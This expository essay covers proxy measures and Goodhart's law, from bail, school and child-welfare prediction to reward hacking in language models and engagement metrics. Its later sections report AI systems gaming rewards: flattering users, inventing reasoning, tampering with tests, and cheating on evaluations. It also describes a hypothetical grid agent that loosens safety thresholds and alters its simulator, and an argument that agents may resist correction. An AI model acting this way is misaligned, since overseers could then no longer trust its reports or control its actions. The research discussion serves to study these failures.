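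The researchers used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others and that cases reach them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 fail to appear. The model then picks 10 of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to detain. If 6 of those 10 failed to appear, 12 failures remain among the other 80, two fewer than among the 80 the strict judge released. This comparison counts only defendants who were released, so the researchers know whether each one appeared.

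Using this method, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that stricter judges could have reduced failures to appear by the same amount while detaining only about half as many additional people. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

Their best-known estimates are larger but less certain. A rule based on the model could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. In these simulations, the rule releases some people whom judges had detained. The researchers had to use the outcomes of released defendants with similar records to estimate what those people would have done, which reintroduces the problem that the comparison between judges avoids.

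Judges may also have had other aims. If they cared more about violence than about missed hearings, a model trained on missed hearings might beat them at something they weren't trying to do. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore tested their rule on other outcomes. The rule also reduced new arrests, including arrests for violent crimes, and models trained on different combinations of outcomes also did better than the judges. The gains were almost as large when the rule had to keep the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail from increasing.

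These tests make it much less likely that the model does better only because its target is too narrow, but they can't account for consequences that no one recorded. For example, a week in jail may make one defendant lose her job and do little harm to another, so a judge may be sensible to release the first. Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that setting higher bail can make people more likely to reoffend, a later harm that a model of behaviour before trial would not capture. The arrest data used in some of the tests also has the label bias described earlier.

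Even a good model may lead to the wrong intervention if its developers consider only detention. Someone likely to miss a hearing because she has no transport is high-risk, but giving her a ride might solve the problem and cost less than detaining her. For rides, k varies from person to person, so the court would again need to know whom a ride would help.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin

Schools cannot prevent dropout as reliably as jail prevents missed hearings. Starting in middle school, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System estimates how likely students are to graduate on time and labels some as high-risk so that schools can help them. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with nearly ten years of data.

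The predictions sorted students well by risk. To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students whose scores were just high enough for a label with students whose scores fell just short. These two groups are almost the same on average, so a difference in their graduation rates is probably due to the label. The system might have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but the researchers could not rule out that it had no effect.

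This result does not show that the system failed. The comparison applies to students near the cut-off, and a small improvement could have gone undetected. A school may also have read the warnings but had no money to act on them, in which case the result is little evidence of whether mentors or tutors work. But Wisconsin introduced the system to help more students graduate, and accurate predictions alone do not show that it did.

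Perdomo and colleagues also argue that schools may not need individual predictions. Dropout is concentrated in certain schools and districts, and students within a school often face similar risks. Suppose a state has ten schools with 100 students each. In two of them 30 students drop out, and in each of the others 3 do. If the state offers help to everyone in those two schools, it reaches 60 of the 84 students who would drop out, without scoring any students. An individual model might find a few more, but the state could also use the money to improve the two schools, an option people tend to overlook when they work from a list of names.

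### Child-welfare screening

A child-protection agency wants to prevent serious harm to children, most of which happens out of its sight. Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which hotline calls to investigate. The tool originally predicted whether there would be another call about the same child within two years if staff did not investigate, and whether the child would be placed in foster care within two years if they did. The county later dropped the prediction about another call and kept the one about foster care.

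Neither event is harm to a child. A neighbour or teacher decides whether to call, and officials and a court decide whether to remove a child. If a child suffers abuse that nobody reports, the records show no bad outcome. If officials remove a child because her family has no heating, the prediction counts as correct, even if a grant for a new boiler would have been enough. Labels are also selective, because the county learns an investigation's outcome only if it carries one out. Wang and colleagues add that the data come largely from public services, which better-off families seldom use, so there is less data about them.

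The prediction still has some connection with harm. A 2020 study by Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, and her colleagues found that children with high scores had received hospital treatment for injuries more often than children with low scores. Hospitals keep their records separately from the agency's placement decisions, so the finding is useful evidence, but it does not show whether an investigation would have prevented the injuries.

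New York City chose a target closer to harm. According to the news site Defector, the city's Administration for Children's Services has used a score since 2018 to identify children at high risk of severe harm. Its developers trained the model on 279 variables, using cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended with a child severely harmed. The agency says the score only helps it choose which cases staff review, and that people make the final decisions.

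Critics quoted by Defector object that many of the variables, such as how a family manages its money, describe poverty. The variables also include past contact with the agency, even if an earlier investigation found nothing. Richard Wexler, who directs a group that campaigns for child-welfare reform, argues that such models' predictions are self-fulfilling. If officials mistake a family's poverty for neglect this year and the family is still poor next year, they may well make the same mistake again, and the model will seem to have been right.

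Wexler's argument fits a model of foster-care placements well. It applies less directly to severe harm, because officials cannot create a broken arm by misjudging a family. But an agency usually has to learn about the injury and decide who caused it, and it learns more about families it already watches. New York's choice also has a potential benefit, because a score that accurately tracked severe harm could direct staff away from many poor families who pose no danger to their children. In 2023, three-quarters of the agency's cases alleged only neglect, and it found almost 80% of all cases unsubstantiated.

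Predicting a child's risk also does not establish whether attention from the agency helps. Defector mentions a study of 3.4 million foster-care records that found no relationship between removing children from their homes and child mortality. Deaths are rare and are only one kind of harm, so the finding does not show that removal never protects a child. But it suggests that a county cannot assume the children at highest risk would gain most from removal.

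### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues think these problems are typical. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future outcome and make a decision about that person based on the prediction. The term covers a college that admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not one that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and examined eight of the most consequential in detail.

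"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions of what they will do. Predictions may not lead to good interventions, and the outcome a model predicts may differ from the one decision-makers care about. Models are often used on people unlike those in their training data, social outcomes are hard to predict, and error rates differ between groups in ways that better modelling cannot remove. Giving people a real chance to appeal is expensive, and people change their behaviour to get better scores. The paper reports at least partial evidence for every objection in all eight cases it examines.

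Their evidence on accuracy is strong for some systems. The health software company Epic claimed an AUC of at least 0.76 for its sepsis prediction tool, but outside researchers who tested it in 2021 measured 0.63. Guessing would score 0.5. Even death is hard to predict a year ahead. Autor's lecture describes research on Medicare, the American health insurance programme mainly for older people, in which only about one in ten of those who died within a year had a predicted risk of death above 50% at the start. An insurer hoping to save money by identifying patients certain to die would find almost none.

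Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", which means that developers should have to justify using them before anyone else has to prove them harmful. To show why, they imagine a state that replaces its minimum driving age with a model of accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10% more of them. But the accident count leaves out other effects. Families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their children's scores, parents can't plan around when a child will be allowed to drive, and teenagers who fail don't know why.

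The usual reply is that a fair test compares a model with the decisions people make now. Judges are inconsistent, caseworkers have prejudices, and neither has to write down what they are aiming for. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these failings. Several of their objections also apply to people, since a judge who considers a defendant's past arrests relies on biased records too. A flawed model may be the better choice if people's decisions are worse.

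The bail study is the best evidence for this reply. It compared a model with real judges on the same kind of cases, where the immediate effect of the decision is clear, and the model did better on several outcomes. But judges do not have to follow a model's advice. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky after it required judges to consider a risk score. She reported in 2018 that the number of people released before trial rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits. A simulation that assumes judges always follow the model can therefore greatly overstate the benefit to a court.

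Sometimes people are right to ignore a score. For a time, a technical fault in Allegheny's system gave hotline staff incorrect scores for some children. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were more likely to override a recommendation when its score was wrong, even though they could not see the correct one. A person who uses the model may make better decisions than either the model alone or the existing human process, so all three are candidates.

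Machine learning systems should also be compared with simple rules. Wang and colleagues cite research in which formulas that a person could work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. COMPAS, a commercial tool, predicts reoffending from 137 pieces of information, but a model that used only two did nearly as well. Showing that COMPAS predicts better than a judge is therefore not enough to show that a court should buy it.

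The Wisconsin case is the clearest support for the critics, and comparing the model with human judgement does little to weaken it. Even if the model identifies future dropouts more accurately than teachers do, the school gains nothing from that accuracy if the help it then gives those students doesn't work. And if whole schools need help, identifying individual students may be the wrong task.

The liver score partly supports each side. Someone has to decide who gets a liver, so removing the algorithm would bring back another rule, and early results suggest this one saved lives. But the American and Eurotransplant schemes do not give priority by age, and a patient who loses out because of a five-year horizon is right to ask why the UK chose it. The burden of proof that Wang and colleagues propose seems reasonable here. Before the scheme began, NHS Blood and Transplant could have used the same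 predictions to publish the ages of the likely winners and losers under several horizons.

Comparing Allegheny's child welfare tool with its call screeners is not enough, because the tool could predict foster care better and still send investigators to families they cannot help. A county could learn more by varying its response to borderline calls, perhaps offering some families practical support instead of an investigation, and comparing the children's injuries over the next few years. The trial would have to exclude calls that suggest immediate danger, where a mistake would do the most harm.

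## What optimisation does to an imperfect proxy

Allegheny's screening tool can only rank the families that callers report. If its proxy is poor, it ranks them badly, but it cannot search for families with higher scores. Other systems can search for high scores. A language model can write thousands of answers to one question and keep the one with the best score, and an agent can act on its surroundings until its reward goes up. The harder a system searches, the more optimisation pressure it puts on its proxy. A proxy that works well under light pressure may become useless or harmful under heavy pressure.

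### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Goodhart remarked in Sydney that statistical regularities collapse under pressure, but he did not explain why. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the collapse, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional mechanism with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and basketball can illustrate the other three too.

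| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is only partly correlated with the goal, so the highest scores owe a lot to other things | The tallest person in a city is probably not its best player |
| Extremal | The link between proxy and goal holds in the ordinary range but not at extreme values | Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
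| Causal | The proxy goes along with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy achieves nothing | Good players own more basketball shoes, but five new pairs won't improve a beginner's game |
| Adversarial | Someone who knows about the proxy manipulates it | A candidate lies about his height |

The variants call for different remedies. A coach can reduce regressional error by watching a trial game as well as measuring height. She needs an experiment to avoid the causal mistake, as does the school that wants to know which students a mentor would help. She can catch players who lie about their height by measuring them herself. *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal variant harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the system's behaviour changes sharply outside the range where anyone has observed it.

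### When the error is noise

The regressional variant has simple mathematics. Suppose an employer tests applicants. Let U be an applicant's ability and P their test score, both in points above the average. The score is P = U + N, where N is luck on the day. Assume U and N are independent and normally distributed with mean zero.

If ability (U) and luck (N) have the same variance, their expected values given the score are equal. Since they add up to the score, each is half of it, so we should expect an applicant who scores 20 to have an ability of 10.

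For other variances, find the number k that makes U − kP uncorrelated with P. This is k = Cov(U, P)/Var(P), which equals Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(N)). When normally distributed variables like these are uncorrelated they are also independent, so the score carries no information about U − kP, and the expected value of U − kP stays at zero. Therefore

E[U | P = p] = p × Var(U)/(Var(U) + Var(N)).

If the variance of luck is three times that of ability, an applicant who scores 20 has an expected ability of only 5.

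Expected ability still rises with the score. An employer who tests more people and hires the top scorer will still tend to get a better employee, though not as good as the score suggested. The employer can use the formula to correct for this overestimate, but the correction changes the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 20 on the noisy test predicts 5 points of ability, while a score of 12 on a test where ability and noise have equal variances predicts 6.

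This result depends on the normal distribution, under which very large errors almost never happen. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), study the same sum of a goal and an error with other distributions. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are much more common than huge values of U, then among the top proxy scores, a higher score goes with a lower value of U. They call this a strong Goodhart's law.

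Suppose ability and ordinary luck both have a standard deviation of 10 points, but a rare software fault adds anything from 100 to 10,000 points to a score. A score of 20 still suggests an ability of about 10. A score of 5,000 can only come from the fault, so it is almost no evidence of ability. If the employer tests a million people and hires the top scorer, the new employee will be roughly average.

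### When the proxy leaves something out

Optimisation can also become harmful when the proxy contains no noise. Suppose a call centre has 100 hours of staff time a day. It spends *a* hours on new calls and *b* hours on following up old ones, and the value of its work is *U* = √*a* + √*b*, the same form as in the earlier teacher example. The centre records only new calls, so its scheduling software maximises *P* = √*a*.

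| Hours on new calls (a) | Proxy, √a | Goal, √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first the software helps, because the centre had been neglecting new calls. After 50 hours, each hour it moves loses more in follow-up than it gains in new calls. By 80 hours the proxy has doubled and the centre is no better off than at the start.

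In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that this pattern is general under certain assumptions. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only a smaller number, J. The person always prefers more of each attribute, and every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources. An AI system changes the world bit by bit until the proxy is as high as it can go.

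They prove in their first theorem that if a robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one of them were any higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This is why the call centre ends up with no follow-up.

The final state may still be tolerable, as U never falls below 10 in the example. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. For every level of utility u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u must be compact. This means roughly that pushing any attribute far enough makes the state either impossible or worse than u. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually brings utility below any given u, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough.

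Compactness guarantees that one of the states worth at least u has the highest proxy score among them. From that state, the robot can still raise the proxy by taking a little from an attribute that the proxy omits. The highest proxy scores therefore belong to states worth less than u, and the robot ends up in one of those states. The condition holds, for example, if attributes contribute separately to both utility and cost, no attribute's cost ever gets close to zero, and each attribute's benefit relative to its cost approaches zero as the attribute grows.

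The theorem describes where optimisation leads if it never stops. It does not show that any particular system has gone too far. Anywhere between 20 and 80 hours, the call centre is better off than it was at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the robot could keep every missing attribute at its current level, any rise in a suitable proxy would be a real gain, but the robot would then have to protect attributes that nobody had listed.

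Joar Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that a proxy that differs from the goal is rarely safe to optimise. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering the expected value of the goal. When a system can choose any policy, including policies that pick actions at random with chosen probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, or if it gives every policy the same value and so offers no guidance.

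A proxy that ranks every action correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2 according to the goal, and 0, 1.5 and 2 according to the proxy. A policy that takes the best action 60% of the time and the worst action 40% of the time is worth 1.2 by both measures. A policy that always takes the middle action is worth 1.5 according to the proxy but only 1 according to the goal, so switching to it would improve the proxy score but make the true outcome worse.

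Still, a system that fully maximised this proxy would take the best action every time. A proxy is "hackable" if some change in the system's policy would raise the proxy score but serve the true goal less well, and training may never make that change. Unhackable proxies that differ from the goal can also exist if the system can choose from only a limited set of policies.

### An experiment with reward models

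Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far language models could optimise a learned proxy before the optimisation did harm. The proxy was a reward model, which is normally trained on people's judgements of which of two answers is better and then supplies the reward for training a language model. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its score, called the gold reward, served as the goal. They used this model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained the proxies, reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those choices.

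The researchers optimised each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far each method had moved from the original model using KL divergence, which is zero if two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as those probabilities become more different. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.2 for two answers and 5.9 for a thousand.

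As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold reward R rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at d = 2.5 and falls back to the original model's level by d = 5. The researchers chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on samples of up to 60,000.

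Larger proxies and more training data reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

Normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold reward fell, because it only makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length after answers have become far too long.

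The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, and the researchers warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating a proxy. The gold reward was itself a model, so the experiment measured how far one model's scores departed from another's. It did not measure any difference between the answers that human judges choose and what people actually want.

### Using less optimisation

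If too much optimisation causes the harm, developers can stop optimising early. The call centre would get the best possible result by stopping at 50 hours. But its manager would have to track follow-up work to know when to stop, because the proxy rises smoothly past that point. Gao and colleagues could see the peak only because they had a gold reward to measure. Developers of a real system can pay people to judge samples of its answers during training, which works as long as those people can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good.

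Developers can also penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. In language model training, they often subtract from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. In their experiment, Gao and colleagues found this no better than stopping training early, because the gold reward at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty. They cautioned that the result might depend on their training settings.

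Whether the penalty protects the goal also depends on how often large errors occur. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that a suitably weak KL penalty lets optimisation improve performance on the goal if the proxy's error is independent of the goal and light-tailed, meaning that large errors are extremely rare. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an enormous proxy reward while staying very close to the original model and doing no better on the goal.

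For example, suppose one answer in a million contains a glitch that the reward model scores at a million points, and training raises the share of such answers to 1%. The average reward rises by about 10,000 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08, which is less than picking the better of two answers would produce. The other 99% of answers are no better than before, so users gain nothing.

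Kwa and colleagues tested some existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, which is encouraging. But errors too rare to appear in a test may still occur in training. Also, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on the answer's quality. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that developers cannot tell in advance where a proxy will fail.

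In 2016 the computer scientist Jessica Taylor proposed another limit, called a quantiliser. It ranks a trusted set of actions, such as those that human experts have taken, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. The expected harm is then at most 1/q times what it would be if the system picked from the whole set. If one expert action in 100,000 is disastrous and q is 1%, the chance of picking a disastrous action is at most one in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but over 1,000 decisions the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63%. A quantiliser also can't do much better than the best experts, so it is less useful for problems that experts cannot solve.

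Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues assume less about the error. They require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy, such as the current system, normally meets. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use this idea for robust training. They treat every reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy as a possible goal, and train the policy to do as well as it can under the worst of them. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the new policy's improvement in true reward is at least

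r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − p²).

Here p is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its behaviour differs from the reference policy's. χ² grows quickly when the new policy spends time in situations that were rare under the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and p is 1. If χ² is 1.5, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.38. If the new policy earns the same proxy reward in much less familiar situations, so that χ² is 5, the formula gives 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, and the new policy might be worse than the reference policy.

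Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw's in five test environments. However, their guarantee covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits. The true reward could be anything in other situations. Developers must also choose a value for r, and estimating r requires at least some observations of the goal.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives less weight to rewards on which several models or several judges disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small simulated tasks. The judges were simulated too. The method assumes that disagreement is a sign of error, so it would miss an error that everyone shares. Medical costs, for instance, are a precise label that different auditors would agree on, and they still misled the care-management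 algorithm. (A different approach treats the reward that developers write as evidence of what they want, and leaves the system uncertain about the rest.)

### Reward hacking in current models

Reward hacking is now common in training large models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the forms it takes. Models pad their answers or agree with users because the judges behind the reward tended to prefer such answers. Some invent reasoning to support an answer they reached by a shortcut. Models that can use tools sometimes interfere with the tests or records that determine their reward.

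Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Flattery doesn't affect the checker's result, but that result is still a proxy. A program may pass all its tests and fail on the next input, and a checker that tests only the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a valid proof. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe this as compression, because the reward reduces many qualities to one number, so different behaviours can get the same score. They call reward hacking the "inevitable consequence" of optimising such a reward. This seems too strong for a game like chess, where a programmer can write down the whole objective, but it fits open-ended tasks better.

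Gaming also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR reported that one model's horizon ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. Counting cheating as success includes tasks that the model did not really do, while counting it as failure may make the estimate too low, since the model might have managed some of those tasks without cheating.

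These findings show that capable models game their scores, but not how often this happens in everyday use, where tasks and incentives differ from those in tests. Wang, Tian and colleagues also point to recent evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can become deceptive in other tasks. If that holds widely, developers have reason to worry even about hacks that are harmless in themselves.

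### From reward hacking to catastrophe

A padded answer is a nuisance, but some researchers expect the same mechanism to cause disasters in much more capable systems. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue this in detail in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They accept that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that developers can usually correct a reward once they notice a fault. They are concerned about consequentialist objectives, which score the outcomes of an agent's actions rather than the actions themselves. Such objectives are attractive because they let an agent find solutions that nobody knows how to specify, but the same freedom allows harmful strategies that developers did not think to forbid.

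In one thought experiment, an agent maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold and equipment shuts down to prevent damage. The agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. Outages become rarer, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that made random changes would be much safer, because it would struggle to get any change accepted.

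Marklund and colleagues then ask how much information about the true goal a proxy would need to prevent such outcomes. Suppose only 1% of conceivable outcomes are acceptable, and a capable agent can bring about one outcome in a billion, but nobody knows in advance which ones. If the designer correctly marks a thousand outcomes as acceptable, the agent can probably reach none of them. It will then choose the reachable outcome with the highest proxy score, which has a 99% chance of being unacceptable. The designer would have to mark about a billion outcomes before the agent could expect to reach one.

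Marklund and colleagues prove that the proxy must contain at least D/p bits of information about the true goal. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent can bring about any single outcome, and D increases as acceptable outcomes become rarer. If p is one in a billion and the agent must reach an acceptable outcome half the time, D is about 2.3, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. A judge's choice between two answers supplies at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues think real tasks would need far more than 2.3 billion bits, since describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes.

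The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Under a similar assumption, specifying the winner of every possible chess game would take an impossibly long list, yet the rules of chess fit on a few pages. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value. But the values of different groups are still independent, so an agent can't apply a principle such as "don't endanger people" from one group to the next. The theorem strongly supports the claim that nobody could specify a goal without any pattern, but it doesn't establish how much pattern human goals have or how well a machine can learn it.

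Sceptics think a machine can learn much of the true goal. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has called the "dumb superintelligence" a myth, because a system clever enough to outwit humanity should also understand what people mean by their instructions. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that language models pick up widely shared values from their training text, and that developers can inspect and adjust an artificial network far more freely than they could a human brain. If they are right, a model has much more information about human goals than the judgements in its reward data provide.

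Understanding a goal doesn't ensure that a model will pursue it, because training may reward something else. METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model cheated on a task and, when asked afterwards whether it had done what the user intended, answered that it had not. This weakens the argument from understanding, but developers may still be able to control such models by training them not to cheat, using the models' own knowledge of people's intentions.

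The catastrophe argument also assumes that the agent knows its environment and pursues a fixed objective as far as it can. Marklund and colleagues note that developers usually stop training current systems early and then run them with fixed parameters, so the systems do not explicitly optimise any objective while people use them. Some researchers worry that these systems may still behave as if they were optimising one, but the theorem does not cover this case. Marklund and colleagues also prove that optimising even a crude proxy by some limited amount can be better than not optimising, but their proof does not specify that amount.

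Maier and colleagues add a reason why people might be unable to intervene. An agent can achieve almost any objective more fully if it keeps running and gains resources, so strong optimisation would favour resisting correction. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that some dispute it. They also argue that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default, because developers cannot show that a system's errors meet the conditions for a milder result. But not knowing how the errors are distributed justifies caution without showing that they are heavy-tailed.

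A misspecified objective therefore leads to catastrophe only if the harm is severe and people miss their chance to stop it. Wiener attached the second condition to his warning in 1960. The energy grid meets it because the number of outages keeps falling until the blackout. A utility could make the blackout much less likely by keeping the safety thresholds and the simulator out of the agent's reach. It is harder to protect people this way from a general-purpose agent with access to their money, messages and code, because nobody can list everything it should leave alone.

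## Clicks, watch time and approval as measures of what people want

Online platforms optimise rough proxies on a huge scale, because their software can choose from billions of posts or videos for each user. Most of these proxies count behaviour, such as clicks, minutes watched, comments, or thumbs-up ratings on a chatbot's answers. The platforms assume that people's choices show what they want, an idea economists call revealed preference.

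Behaviour has some advantages over surveys as a measure of what people want. Users constantly produce behavioural data at almost no cost to the platform, while few of them answer surveys. Behaviour is also harder to fake than an opinion. Someone who likes to think she loves documentaries can easily say so in a survey, but she has to spend an evening to watch one. Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded.

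But someone still has to interpret the behaviour. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported on an interview that YouTube published in September 2026 with Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery. He described a viewer who seemed to be missing a creator's recent uploads. With the viewer's permission, his team checked the logs and found that YouTube had recommended those uploads 19 times without the viewer noticing. A system that treated every unclicked recommendation as a refusal would have classified this person as having lost interest in the creator.

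### Two systems in one user

People also choose things they don't want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

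Their model divides a user into two systems. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model takes its preferences to be what the person really wants. Suppose the user watches videos one after another. Let v be the average value of a video to system 2, and W the value of whatever else she could do with the time. After each video, system 2 wants another with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Each video also has a probability p of hooking system 1, in which case she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Once system 2 has had enough, more videos are worth nothing to it, but she keeps watching until one fails to hook her. On average that adds p/(1 − p) videos. The expected number of videos T and the expected net benefit S are therefore

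T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, system 2 decides not to visit the site at all, and both T and S are zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. System 2 then wants five videos and gains 1 from each.

| Chance that a video hooks system 1 (p) | Videos watched (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
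| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

As the platform makes its videos harder to stop watching, her viewing time doubles while her benefit disappears. Then she quits "cold turkey". The platform could instead have kept p at 0 and found videos that stay interesting for longer, raising q to 0.875. She would then watch eight videos and gain 8. At p = 0.75 she also watches eight videos but gains only 2, so the platform can't distinguish the two cases from how long she stays.

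The same change often makes a video both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable. Suppose v = 2 + p, with everything else as before. Her benefit is then highest at p ≈ 0.55, where she watches about 6 videos and gains 6.5. A platform that maximised viewing would raise p to about 0.9, where she watches about 14 videos and gains nothing. The best design for her therefore has some pull, and engagement is a good guide to her benefit until p passes about 0.55.

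The platform in this model has no advertisers and is designed only to make its users happy, but it still harms them because it misreads their behaviour. Removing the profit motive would therefore not be enough to fix the problem. However, the model doesn't show how common such harm is. It also assumes that system 2 is always right, but someone who thinks she should be learning Spanish may enjoy football clips more than she admits.

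### YouTube from clicks to surveys

YouTube has changed its measure of what viewers want several times. Its recommendations once favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and what a 2012 post by YouTube called "cleavage thumbnails". A later account by YouTube describes a tennis fan who wants highlights from Wimbledon but clicks on one video after another of people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each click counts as a success, even though she has not yet found the highlights.

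In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time, first in suggested videos and then in search. Views immediately fell by 20%. In a post announcing the search change, YouTube explained the choice in terms of revealed preference: "If viewers are watching more YouTube, it signals to us that they're happier". It added that more viewing would bring its partners more revenue, and that households still spent several hours a day on television. Some creators shortened their videos, hoping that more viewers would reach the end, while others lengthened them. YouTube warned in the post that either approach could backfire, because the system measured how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

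Watch time solved the tennis fan's problem but could not identify viewing that people regretted. YouTube later gave the example of staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. According to Fortune (2019), the company says it changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. If a viewer spends 40 minutes on a video she gives two stars and 10 minutes on one she gives five, her watch time is 50 minutes and her valued watchtime is 10.

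Most viewers don't fill in these surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings they would have given. YouTube checks the predictions against survey answers held back from training. This is a sensible test of accuracy for viewers who answer surveys, but it can't detect errors for those who don't, whose tastes may differ.

YouTube also has goals besides satisfying viewers. The company says it doesn't want to recommend videos claiming that the Earth is flat, even to people who report being very satisfied with them. It pays people to assess how trustworthy videos are, trains a model on their assessments, and recommends the least trustworthy videos less. This is a judgement about what is good for society, and no measure of viewers' satisfaction could replace it. Acting on such judgements needn't reduce viewing, though. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by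 0.5% over two and a half months.

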